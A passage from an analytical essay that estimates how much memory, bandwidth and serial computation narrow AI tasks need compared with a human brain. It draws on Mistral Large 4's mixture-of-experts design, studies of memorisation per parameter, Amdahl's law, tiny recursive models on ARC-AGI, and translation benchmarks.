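The throughput that one user requires is a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes compared with the brain, has about 80 times that throughput, and its bandwidth of about 1,000 GB per second is twice what the model needs. But the card has only 24 GB of memory, so it would take 44 cards to hold the model. Together they would have more than 3,000 times the throughput that one user requires.

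Sources differ slightly on the active count. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model card published with the final parameters puts it at about 52 billion, which would raise the bandwidth to 520 GB per second.

Storing each parameter less precisely reduces both memory and bandwidth. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that a version with four bits per parameter takes up about 610 GB and that Mistral specifies four data-centre GPUs to run it. No current Mac can hold that version, even with 512 GB of memory. Other developers have compressed the model to as little as 233 GB, but Lautier found no public measurement of what the model loses as a result.

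Keeping most of the parameters on a disk would also save memory, but it would slow the machine down. If the machine had to read 32 GB from a disk at 10 GB per second for each token, a token would take more than three seconds and a page of 500 tokens nearly half an hour. The court that can wait a week for its transcript might accept this, but a broadcaster could not.

### How a mixture of experts works

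Large 4 can leave most of its parameters idle because it is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many smaller networks ("experts") of which it uses only a few at a time. news.at puts the number at 128, with four chosen for each step and one more that is always in use. In outline, such a model handles a token like this:

1. It turns the token into a long list of numbers.
2. In the first layer, it combines this list with information from earlier tokens.
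3. A small network called the router gives each of the 128 experts a score for this token.
4. The four experts with the highest scores process the list, and so does the shared expert.
5. The layer adds up their results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the total to the next layer.
6. The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which makes a fresh choice. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to predict the next token.

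The 124 experts that a token skips contain the other 1,001 billion parameters, or about 8 billion each across all layers. The four chosen experts contain about 32 billion. The remaining 17 billion or so are in parts that every token uses, including the shared expert.

The router chooses experts only when it processes a token, and its choice changes from token to token. All the experts therefore have to stay in memory, as the hosting company Thunder Compute explains in a guide to running Mistral's models. The number of active parameters determines the speed and the amount of computation per token, while the total number determines how many GPUs the owner has to rent.

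Mistral also makes a smaller model, Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters in total and 128 experts, four of them active per token. According to Thunder Compute, it fits on one data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory.

### Serving many users from one copy

A company that runs Large 4 for many users doesn't need a separate copy of the model for each. It can collect one token from each user, read an expert's parameters once, and apply them to all the tokens that need that expert. This reduces the number of reads per token, but each token still takes 10^11 operations.

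The saving is slow to appear in a mixture of experts because different tokens need different experts. If the router chose at random, the chance that n tokens would all skip a particular expert is (124/128)^n. With 100 users, the machine would need 96% of the experts in each layer at every step. On that assumption, at ten tokens per second for each user, the requirements are:

| Users at once | Parameters read per step (GB) | Total bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth per user (GB/s) | Total throughput (FLOP/s) |
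|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 490 | 490 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 298 | 2,980 | 298 | 10^13 |
| 100 | 1,007 | 10,070 | 101 | 10^14 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 10.5 | 10^15 |

With 1,000 users, the machine uses as much throughput as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, while its total bandwidth is only about 21 times what a single user needs. NVIDIA claims its hardware can run the previous model, Large 3, at more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt, with each user receiving 40 tokens per second. That would be 125,000 users per megawatt, or eight watts each. Although this is NVIDIA's own figure, it shows how much power can be saved by sharing a machine.

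A robot or a hearing aid has only one user, so it doesn't get this benefit. A large model is therefore cheapest to run in a data centre, and the case for a small model is stronger in a machine that has to work alone.

These sums leave out the data that a language model stores about the text so far. It stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and reads them when it writes the next. This data differs between users, so time-sharing doesn't reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes up 100 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would then need 10 GB, and reading all of it ten times a second would take 100 GB per second. For 1,000 such users, the data would fill 10 TB, far more than the model itself. Conversations can be longer still, since Mistral lists a limit of one million tokens for Large 4, but developers can shrink the data or skip parts of it.

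The calculations also leave out traffic between GPUs and the difference between rated and actual bandwidth, and they assume that ten tokens per second is fast enough. At that rate, if a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits more than eight minutes. Answering in ten seconds would require 50 times the bandwidth, or about 25 TB per second for a single user.

### Are experts like brain regions?

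A mixture of experts appears to resemble a brain with specialised regions, because both store a great deal and use little of it at any moment. Large 4 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, and Lennie calculated that the energy available to the cortex allows only a few per cent of its neurons to be strongly active at once.

But the face area does the same kind of work for years, whereas a router may send two neighbouring words to different experts. Developers also usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, since an expert that receives few tokens wastes memory. This makes it less likely that an expert will handle only chess or only faces.

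In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues at Mistral looked for specialisation in an earlier model with eight experts per layer. They compared which experts the router chose for texts on different subjects, including biology and philosophy, and found no obvious pattern by topic. They did find patterns related to the form of the text. For example, the router often sent the word "self" in computer code to the same expert.

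Models with more, smaller experts seem to divide their work more by subject. Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, used a few examples from a subject to find the experts that mattered most for it in DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts in most layers. They deleted half the experts and reported comparable performance on that subject. This is closer to the evidence from brain injuries because it shows which parts a task can do without, but it shrinks the model only by about half.

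Mixture-of-experts models weaken the case for single-purpose machines in one respect. A general model of this kind already leaves most of its parameters idle for each token, so removing the idle ones saves memory but no operations. The single-purpose machine needs less throughput only if its task also requires fewer active parameters.

### How much a brain stores

Comparing these memory figures with a brain's requires an estimate of how much a brain stores, and such estimates differ enormously. One approach is to count synapses and multiply by the information in each. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*, measured synapses in a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found pairs of synapses that connected the same two neurons. Both synapses in a pair had the same history of signals, so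 any difference in size between them had to be random. The differences were small enough to distinguish about 26 sizes, which corresponds to 4.7 bits per synapse (2^4.7 ≈ 26).

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the human brain. At 4.7 bits each, these would hold roughly 100 to 190 TB. The calculation assumes that synapses throughout the human brain resemble those in one part of the rat brain, and that the brain uses every distinguishable synapse size. Sandberg and Bostrom's simplest level of emulation needs 8,000 TB, because an emulation stores more than the strength of each connection.

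The psychologist Thomas Landauer instead measured what people remember. *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) uses experiments on reading and on memory for pictures and words to estimate how fast people take in information that they can later recall or recognise. The rate was around two bits per second. Allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated that this adds up to about 10^9 bits over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes, which is roughly a millionth of the estimate from synapses. Turing thought the same number of binary digits would be enough for the imitation game.

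The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Landauer's tests covered knowledge that people could show they had learned, but not what a brain must store to see, keep its balance or separate one spoken word from the next. Brains may also store the same information many times. Landauer's figure may be the better guide for a task that consists mostly of remembering facts, but a task that relies on perception could need far more memory.

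### How much a parameter stores

An eight-bit parameter usually holds less than eight bits of what the network has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The networks stored about two bits per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times during training, and about one bit if they saw it 100 times. Reducing the precision to eight bits after training did not reduce capacity, but at four bits capacity fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts network with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less than an ordinary network of the same total size, although the mixture used less than a tenth of its parameters for each token. The experts that are not used for one token therefore hold knowledge that the model uses for others.

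Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) obtained a higher figure in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* They trained networks on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the amount per parameter only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. The two studies count different things, and neither used a model close to the size of Large 4.

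At 3.6 bits per parameter, Large 4 could hold about 3.8 × 10^12 bits, or 470 GB. This is between 1/400 and 1/220 of the estimate from synapses, but nearly 4,000 times Landauer's estimate. The smallest compressed file that Lautier lists is 233 GB, which is less than 1.8 bits per parameter. If training had filled the model to capacity, compressing it to that size would lose about half of what it had learned. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a transcription machine that needed 10^9 bits would require only about 280 million parameters.

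### Communication inside the brain

Storage is of little use if the information can't reach the place that needs it in time. For its whole-brain estimate, AI Impacts measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from a test for supercomputers in which the machine searches a large random network by following every link. Each link that it follows is one traversed edge. In a brain, the nearest equivalent is a spike crossing a synapse, so AI Impacts multiplied the number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

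(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The best computer in the 2014 rankings, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, slightly above the bottom of the brain's range and about 1/28 of the top. Its throughput was about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, well above Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A forecaster would have judged Sequoia far ahead of a brain based on throughput alone, but probably behind based on communication.

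AI Impacts suspects that communication is the tighter limit for brains as well as for computers. The group estimates that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals along its fibres, which make up much of its mass. The brain would probably not have evolved to devote so much energy and mass to communication if it gained little from it. However, the group acknowledges that a computer with a different design might have a different bottleneck.

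The measure also treats a spike as equivalent to following a link, and ignores signals within neurons. The networks in the test have about 32 links per node, against several thousand per neuron. AI Impacts expects this gap to matter little, because the time for a search depends mainly on the total number of links. It also thinks random networks are an especially hard case. If most of the brain's connections are short, they may be easier for a computer to follow.

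The ratio between a brain and Large 4 is roughly the same for bandwidth as for throughput. If each synaptic event requires one byte, the brain's range corresponds to 18 to 640 TB per second, or 37 to 1,300 times what Large 4 needs for one user. A computer simulating neurons would have more trouble than a language model in reaching the bandwidth it needs, because the connections it reads are scattered through memory. A language model reads its parameters in long blocks, which memory chips do fastest.

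Small machines also have a communication advantage that the throughput formula doesn't include. According to AI Impacts, the number of links a computer needs for fast communication grows faster than its number of processors. A machine for a task that uses a hundredth of the brain may therefore need less than a hundredth of the wiring, particularly if the task uses only a few neighbouring regions.

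Even without that advantage, the saving is large. At the prices AI Impacts used, a brain's worth of TEPS cost between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour, so a hundredth of that would have cost between $47 and $1,700 per hour. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS per dollar grows tenfold every four years. At that rate, the single-purpose machine would reach any given price eight years earlier than a machine with a whole brain's TEPS.

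### Computing again instead of storing

A machine with too little memory to store all its numbers can sometimes recompute them as needed. Carlsmith reports that Izhikevich's brain-sized simulation did this with its connections, which would have taken 10,000 TB to store. This worked because a short rule determined all the connections.

A computer can also use more memory to do less computation. Chess endgame tables give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces and take up about 18 TB. A program that consults them can skip the search for those positions. In principle, a large enough table could replace all computation, but Carlsmith excludes memory on that scale from his estimates as unrealistic.

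Language models save a lot of computation by storing their notes on earlier text. Without them, Large 4 would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. After 10,000 tokens, that would take about 10^15 operations per token instead of 10^11. At ten tokens per second, this would be ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain.

Trading time for memory can take much less extra work if the program stores some results and recomputes the rest. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, applied this method to training, which normally requires the computer to keep the results of every layer. With 100 layers, it can keep every tenth result and recompute the nine in between when it needs them. It then holds about 20 results at a time instead of 100, and the extra work is roughly equal to running the network once more.

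The computer scientist Ryan Williams showed in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) how far this kind of saving can go in theory. He proved that any calculation taking t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes (a simple mathematical model of a computer) can be done with memory proportional to √(t log t). The best general result before his, from the 1970s, was t / log t. The proof works roughly like this:

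1. Divide the t steps into blocks of b steps. The machine moves along its tapes one cell at a time, so in each block it can change only short stretches of them.
2. The result of a block depends on the results of a few earlier blocks. Tracing these back gives a branching tree with up to t/b levels.
3. The obvious way to work through the tree keeps a result of about b bits at every level, which adds up to about t bits and saves nothing.
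4. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to use the same memory for several levels at once. Their method calculates with memory that already holds other data, then restores that data afterwards. It needs only about b + (t/b) × log b bits.
5. If b is close to √(t log t), the whole calculation fits in a multiple of √(t log t) bits.

For 10^12 steps, the formula gives about 6 million bits, or less than a megabyte, ignoring constant factors. But a computer could not practically run Large 4 in so little memory, because the method saves space by recalculating the same results over and over, and the number of steps can grow exponentially with √(t log t). For 10^12 original steps, the new number of steps could have millions of digits. Williams's theorem does not give engineers a usable method, but it is important because it shows that memory is in some ways a more powerful resource than time,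 which had been very hard to prove.

It also counts only working memory, not the input, which the machine can reread any number of times. A trained network's parameters would be part of that input, so the 1.05 TB would still have to be stored somewhere. No short rule generates them, whereas one did generate Izhikevich's connections. In principle a machine could recreate the parameters by repeating the training, but it would then have to store the training data and perform far more operations than it takes to write a token.

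## Serial speed and parallel hardware

A machine with enough memory for a task may still be unable to use all its throughput on that task. Most of a modern machine's throughput comes from thousands of units working at once, and units the task cannot keep busy sit idle, which raises the overhead factor e. Faster units can lower e if their speed allows a long step-by-step method that needs less work than the brain's method.

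### Why clock speeds levelled off

A processor's clock sets how many steps its circuits perform per second. Desktop processors went from about 25 megahertz around 1990 to 3 gigahertz in 2002, a 120-fold increase. If that growth had continued, they would now run at tens of thousands of gigahertz, but the fastest reach only about 6.

Heat stopped the increase. The power that a switching circuit uses is proportional to

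capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance is the charge the circuit stores per volt. Until the mid-2000s, engineers kept the heat under control with a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out in 1974. Each new generation of chips had transistors about 0.7 times as long and wide as the last, with these results:

1. Each transistor took up half the area, because 0.7² is about 0.5.
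2. Its capacitance fell to 0.7 of the old value, and engineers could lower the voltage to 0.7 as well.
3. It could switch about 1.4 times as fast.
4. It therefore used 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of the old power. Twice as many transistors fitted on the chip, so the heat per square millimetre stayed the same.

The rule stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because transistors designed for a very low voltage leak current even when off. If the voltage stays fixed, step 4 becomes 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Manufacturers therefore held the clock speed roughly level and used the extra transistors to build more processing units.

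### Amdahl's law and deadlines

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the drawback of this solution in 1967. If a share s of a job is serial, so that only one processor can work on it, then p processors speed up the job by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/p).

If 5% of a job has to run serially, 10 processors make it 6.9 times faster, 100 make it 16.8 times faster and 1,000 make it 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the serial part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

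The idle processors add to e, since the owner has to install throughput the job can't use. Suppose one processor takes ten seconds to transcribe a phrase, and half a second of that work is serial. The table shows how many processors the machine needs to meet different deadlines.

| Deadline (seconds) | Processors needed | Factor by which idle time multiplies e |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 1.9 |
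| 0.6 | 95 | 5.7 |
| 0.51 | 950 | 48 |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | – |

If a task uses a hundredth of the brain, a factor of 48 from idle time would reduce the machine's advantage from a hundredfold to about twofold.

The problem disappears when there is no deadline. A court with a thousand recordings can give each processor its own recording, so no processor has to wait for another. A deadline can also rule out processing many inputs in one batch to save bandwidth. For example, a self-driving car cannot wait to collect a hundred camera images before deciding whether to brake.

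### Tasks that split well and tasks that don't

The work of filtering an image can be split almost perfectly among parallel processors. To blur or sharpen a picture, a program calculates each new pixel from a small patch of the old picture, so a million processors could each calculate one pixel at the same time. In a post on whether AI software would be serial or parallel, the Foresight Institute listed vision, tree search and statistical methods among the tasks that suit parallel hardware.

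Searching a game tree is harder to divide among processors. Different processors can examine different moves, but a good chess program skips any move that cannot affect its choice, and it often uses the results of earlier moves it has examined to identify which ones to skip. Processors that start on all the moves at once do some work that a single processor would have avoided. Parallel search therefore finishes sooner but takes more operations in total.

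Some calculations can hardly be split among processors. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, while each blank in a hard one depends on others. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

Liu and colleagues formally define a problem as parallel if, for an input of size N, a circuit can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of N and a depth that grows no faster than some power of log N. For an input of a million items, log N is about 20, so a depth of (log N)² would be only about 400 steps. They call a problem inherently serial if no such circuit exists. Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently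 serial, but nobody has proved it.

One likely example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a table with eight entries determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There is no known general way to find a cell's state after a million steps without working through the steps in between. Liu and colleagues make similar arguments about colliding particles and long sequences of decisions, and think mathematical questions are probably serial too. They cite tests on four sets of mathematics problems in which a language model did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a vote among several shorter chains, given the same total number of tokens.

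We can conclude less about particular machines from the theory than these examples suggest. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice or give a good enough approximation. Sudoku is only an illustration, since a solver can have different processors follow up different guesses for a digit. A robot catching a ball needs only a rough forecast of the ball's path for the next second, not an exact simulation of every collision in the room.

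### The hundred-step limit

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the brain has time for only about 100 sequential steps when it recognises an object. A person can recognise an object in about half a second, and a neuron needs a few milliseconds to collect its inputs and respond, taken here as five milliseconds per step. Jacob Cannell reaches a similar figure in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. He allows about ten milliseconds per step, which gives a dozen to a hundred steps for responses that take between a tenth of a second and a second.

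This limit answers much of the objection from parallel hardware. If a person can do a task in half a second, her brain does it in roughly 100 sequential steps, so a method that short must exist. A parallel machine that copied the method would have five milliseconds for each step, or about ten million cycles of a 2-gigahertz clock. It would need enough throughput and bandwidth to finish each step's work in that time, but the number of sequential steps would not make it too slow. The serial share s in Amdahl's formula can therefore be tiny for recognising a face or a spoken word.

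The guarantee is weaker for tasks that take people longer. A chess player who thinks for three minutes has time for about 36,000 steps, and a mathematician who works on a proof for a week has time for more than a hundred million. Human performance on these tasks shows that chains of that length are enough, but not that short ones would be. A machine with a faster clock can complete each step faster.

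In half a second, a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 1.5 billion clock cycles. If each step is an addition that takes four cycles and needs the previous result, it can carry out 375 million steps in a row. If each step has to wait 100 nanoseconds for a number from main memory, it can carry out five million, which is still 50,000 times the brain's limit.

### Would longer chains save work?

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that brains lose little by being slow. A circuit's power use rises in proportion to its speed, so a device that worked like a brain and used 10 watts at 1 kilohertz would need about 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz. He thinks it is better to use a fixed amount of power to run a large memory slowly than a small one fast. He also thinks the brain's circuits have close to the minimum possible depth. He concludes that no mind running on ordinary hardware could think much faster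 than an artificial brain on the same hardware.

A commenter on the essay questioned whether a method with few sequential steps also needs few operations in total. Suppose that some way of processing images takes far fewer operations than the brain's method but needs 1,000 sequential steps per image. Brains could not have evolved to use it, because an animal would need several seconds to see anything. Its absence from brains is therefore no evidence that such a method doesn't exist.

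The commenter doubted that AI researchers would have found such a method by now, since they had borrowed the idea of neural networks from the brain. The commenter thought long chains might well be of little use for images, but was less confident that this was true for reasoning and planning.

Cannell replied that parallel versions of an algorithm tend to need slightly more computation, but that counting operations ignores the energy needed to fetch data from distant parts of a machine. This energy grows with the size of the machine. A parallel design that keeps its memory next to its processing units avoids most of it, though it may need methods that use more memory. He pointed out that an ordinary processor with tens of billions of transistors has a few dozen cores, while a graphics processor with as many transistors has tens of thousands of arithmetic units and runs at a clock speed that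 is not much lower. He agreed that delay also matters, and that a brain's need for short chains might conflict somewhat with saving energy.

The commenter then gave an example of how a strict time limit wastes memory. A programmer who has to calculate the sine of an angle in two clock cycles can only look up the answer in a giant table. With ten cycles, the program can first reduce the angle to a standard range and use a much smaller table. With 200 cycles, it can use a formula and needs no table. For angles stored as 32-bit numbers, the full table would have 2^32 entries and take up about 17 GB, while the formula needs only a few constants. The brain may be full of such tables because it never has time for the formula. The commenter suggested that a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one that handled only the parts of the work that benefit from serial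 speed.

Cannell makes a strong case against a purely serial computer. He calculates that one measuring 10 by 10 centimetres would perform only a few billion operations per second if its program had to fetch data from random places in memory. But the commenter proposed a mostly parallel machine, and Cannell concedes in his reply that parallel methods can require extra computation and memory. The value of e depends on how much extra they require for a particular task. The sine example shows that the extra memory can be enormous, but neither Cannell nor the commenter named a task in vision or hearing for which a long chain is known to save much work.

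### Small networks that run in loops

Experiments in 2025 tested what long chains of steps can do for neural networks. In a single pass, an ordinary transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. A language model can add steps by writing out its reasoning token by token. Another way is to send the result through the same layers again, which adds steps without adding parameters.

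Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their network, HRM, has 27 million parameters in two main modules. One module updates its numbers several times, then the other updates once and gives the first a new starting point. They trained it on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, without first training it on text. In their tests on very hard Sudoku puzzles, ordinary transformers did better when made deeper but not when made wider.

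Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. It uses one network with two layers, and keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. It solves a puzzle as follows:

1. The network updates its notes six times, each time using the puzzle, the current draft and the previous notes.
2. It then updates the draft once, using the notes.
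3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times, which makes 21 passes through two layers, or a depth of 42.
4. It repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times. During training, it receives a correction after each repeat.

A full run is therefore 672 layers deep. Jolicoeur-Martineau calculates a depth of 384 layers for HRM. The table compares the two models with a network of HRM's size that predicts the answer directly. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles, each with two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder version.

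| Correct answers | Direct prediction | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 27 million | 5 to 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0.0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 0.0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |

The Sudoku result comes from a version of TRM that Jolicoeur-Martineau adapted to small grids. The same version solved none of the mazes, so even the network design was specific to the task.

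Depth made a large difference on Sudoku. TRM solved 63.2% of the puzzles with a depth of 7 per repeat, 81.9% with 20, 87.4% with 42 and 84.2% with 72. A network with twice as many layers and about the same total depth solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise too much when they have only 1,000 examples to learn from, but has no theory to support this.

TRM has few parameters but still needs high throughput, because looping, like time-sharing, does not reduce the number of operations. On a 30-by-30 grid, one pass applies about 7 million parameters to 900 positions, which takes roughly 1.3 × 10^10 operations. Twenty-one passes repeated 16 times take about 4 × 10^12. For ARC-AGI, TRM also answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and chooses the most common answer. That brings the total to about 4 × 10^15 operations,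 enough for Mistral Large 4 to write some 40,000 tokens.

Even the memory saving is smaller than the headline figure suggests, because that figure includes only the network. TRM also stores a separate list of 512 numbers for every altered version of every ARC-AGI puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, these lists contain up to 490 million numbers, about 70 times as many as the network. At one byte per number, they would take up half a gigabyte, which is still about 1/2,000 of what Large 4 needs.

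### What caused the gains

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and then changed its parts one at a time. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Replacing the two-module design with an untuned ordinary transformer of the same size lowered performance by no more than about five percentage points. The brain-inspired structure therefore contributed little, and HRM's extra computation may account for part of that difference.

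The outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its answer, mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. But most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. When tested with a single round, a model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Running more rounds at test time added less.

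Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same pattern in a trained copy of TRM. It scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after the last. Voting over 1,000 altered versions raised the score more, from 29.25% to 40%, and can be done entirely in parallel. On ARC-AGI, long chains seem to help a small network more in training than in answering. The Sudoku tests don't show whether the same is true there, because Jolicoeur-Martineau changed the depth in training and in use together.

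A long chain may also contain less reasoning than its length suggests. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) concludes that HRM keeps updating its numbers until they settle, and that it usually stays in the first stable state it reaches, even if that state gives a wrong answer.

Both models must also be trained on each puzzle's example pairs in advance. They receive only an input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, and they learn what the code means during training. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced TRM's codes with a blank or random one, its score fell to zero. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the example pairs of the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% after the full training.

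The training is therefore part of the work of solving the puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau used four H100 GPUs for about three days. At their rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each, the GPUs could have performed about 10^21 operations, or 2.6 × 10^18 for each of the 400 test puzzles. That is an upper limit, because GPUs rarely reach their rated speed. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain would take about 43 minutes to perform 2.6 × 10^18 operations, which is probably longer than most people would spend on one puzzle.

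ARC Prize (2025) describes a still smaller model, CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, which starts each puzzle untrained. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming graphics card and solves 20% of the puzzles.

Large general models have since scored much higher. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and in July 2026 it reported 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. HRM's 32% had cost $1.48 per puzzle, but that price includes training and Gemini's does not, so the comparison is not entirely fair to HRM. The large models may also have seen similar puzzles before. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize noticed that an earlier Gemini model used the benchmark's number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the instructions had not mentioned them.

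The small models show that a network can reach moderate accuracy on one kind of puzzle with very little memory, but not that it can match the accuracy of the best general models or that it needs less throughput.

### Which way parallelism moves e

For quick perceptual tasks, such as recognising a face or a word, parallel hardware hardly changes e. The brain does these tasks in at most about 100 sequential steps, and programs for images and speech consist mainly of large, regular calculations that keep a graphics processor busy. The effect is larger if the machine imitates the brain's sparse signals, because the data are then irregular, not because the calculation needs long chains of steps.

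When a task needs a long chain of sequential steps and has a strict deadline, e rises. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) calls a network that must process its input frame by frame a near worst case for current hardware, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory or for the next small piece of work. Liu and colleagues therefore call for faster sequential processors that move less data.

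The value of e falls when a long chain of steps replaces a large amount of parallel work. Arithmetic is the clearest case, and there is some evidence from robot control. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network has roughly a hundred times as many connections and needs roughly a hundred times as many operations for each decision. Eight layers is well within the brain's limit of 100 steps, so a machine can gain from extra depth even when the chain is short enough for a brain to run.

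## Whether a narrow task can be done by a narrow system

The estimate that transcription uses about 3% of the brain's energy counts only the areas for hearing and language. A typist taking dictation from a surgeon sometimes needs other areas too. "Ileum" (part of the gut) and "ilium" (part of the hip) sound the same, and she can choose between them only if she follows what the surgeon is talking about. If many words were like this, the task fraction f would have to include the areas that apply her medical knowledge, and a machine designed for 3% of a brain would be too small.

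Other tasks may also be broader than they sound. A driver mostly watches the road and steers, but if a mattress is working loose on the roof of the car ahead, it helps to know how mattresses behave in the wind. A doctor giving advice has to guess what the patient left out. The more of the brain such tasks draw on, the less overhead a machine can have before it needs as much capacity as a whole brain.

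### Translation and general knowledge

Drexler treats translation as a well-bounded task, since one piece of text goes in and another comes out. But he writes that it calls for "integrated knowledge of indefinite scope", because a translator as good as a person would have to understand motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects. He leaves this knowledge out of his estimate that translation takes 1% of the brain.

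*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects sentences that expose the difference. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose the female word. To choose correctly, a translator has to infer from the men's record that the nurses are men.

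The benchmark has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Each contributor supplied a correct translation and one or more rules for detecting the mistake, such as "the word for nurse must not be feminine". Zouhar and colleagues accepted an example only if all but two of about ten automatic translations broke a rule. The table gives results for 911 selected written examples. The last column is a standard automatic score, which estimates quality without using a correct translation.

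| Translator | Passed every rule | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.1% | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general) | 43.8% | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | 34.4% | 81.9 |
| Seed-X, 7 billion parameters (translation only) | 3.3% | 82.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 20 billion parameters (general) | 2.5% | 80.7 |
| NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters (translation only) | 2.0% | 78.3 |

The human result is high by design, because the contributors wrote both the translations and the rules. The leading general models did more than ten times as well as the small translation models, but gpt-oss-20b, also a general model, did no better than Seed-X, a small translation model. Judged by the automatic score alone, a small translation model looked as good as Gemini. The human translations also scored below most of the machines' on that measure, and Zouhar and colleagues consider such scores unreliable.

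These examples are unusually hard, so they don't show how often ordinary text requires general knowledge. *OpenWHO* (2025) gives a better idea by comparing Gemini with a larger, 54-billion-parameter version of NLLB on health material, literature and news. When both systems translated one sentence at a time, their scores for overlap with a human translation were within 1.5 points of each other. Gemini scored clearly higher only when it received the whole document. Translating separate sentences to this standard is therefore a narrower task than translating documents.

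Zouhar and colleagues also showed the rules to language models before the models translated. The average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, but only to 12.9% when the models had to write their own rules first. Some of the human-written rules contained the answer, such as one stating that "babka" meant a pastry in that sentence. Even so, the models could usually produce the right wording once told which details to watch for, so much of the difficulty was in identifying those details.

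Translating a sentence requires only a few of the facts a translator knows, so general knowledge may add much more to the memory that translation needs than to f. How much it adds to f depends on how much computation it takes to find the relevant facts, and the models were bad at finding them.

### Protein structure, a closed task

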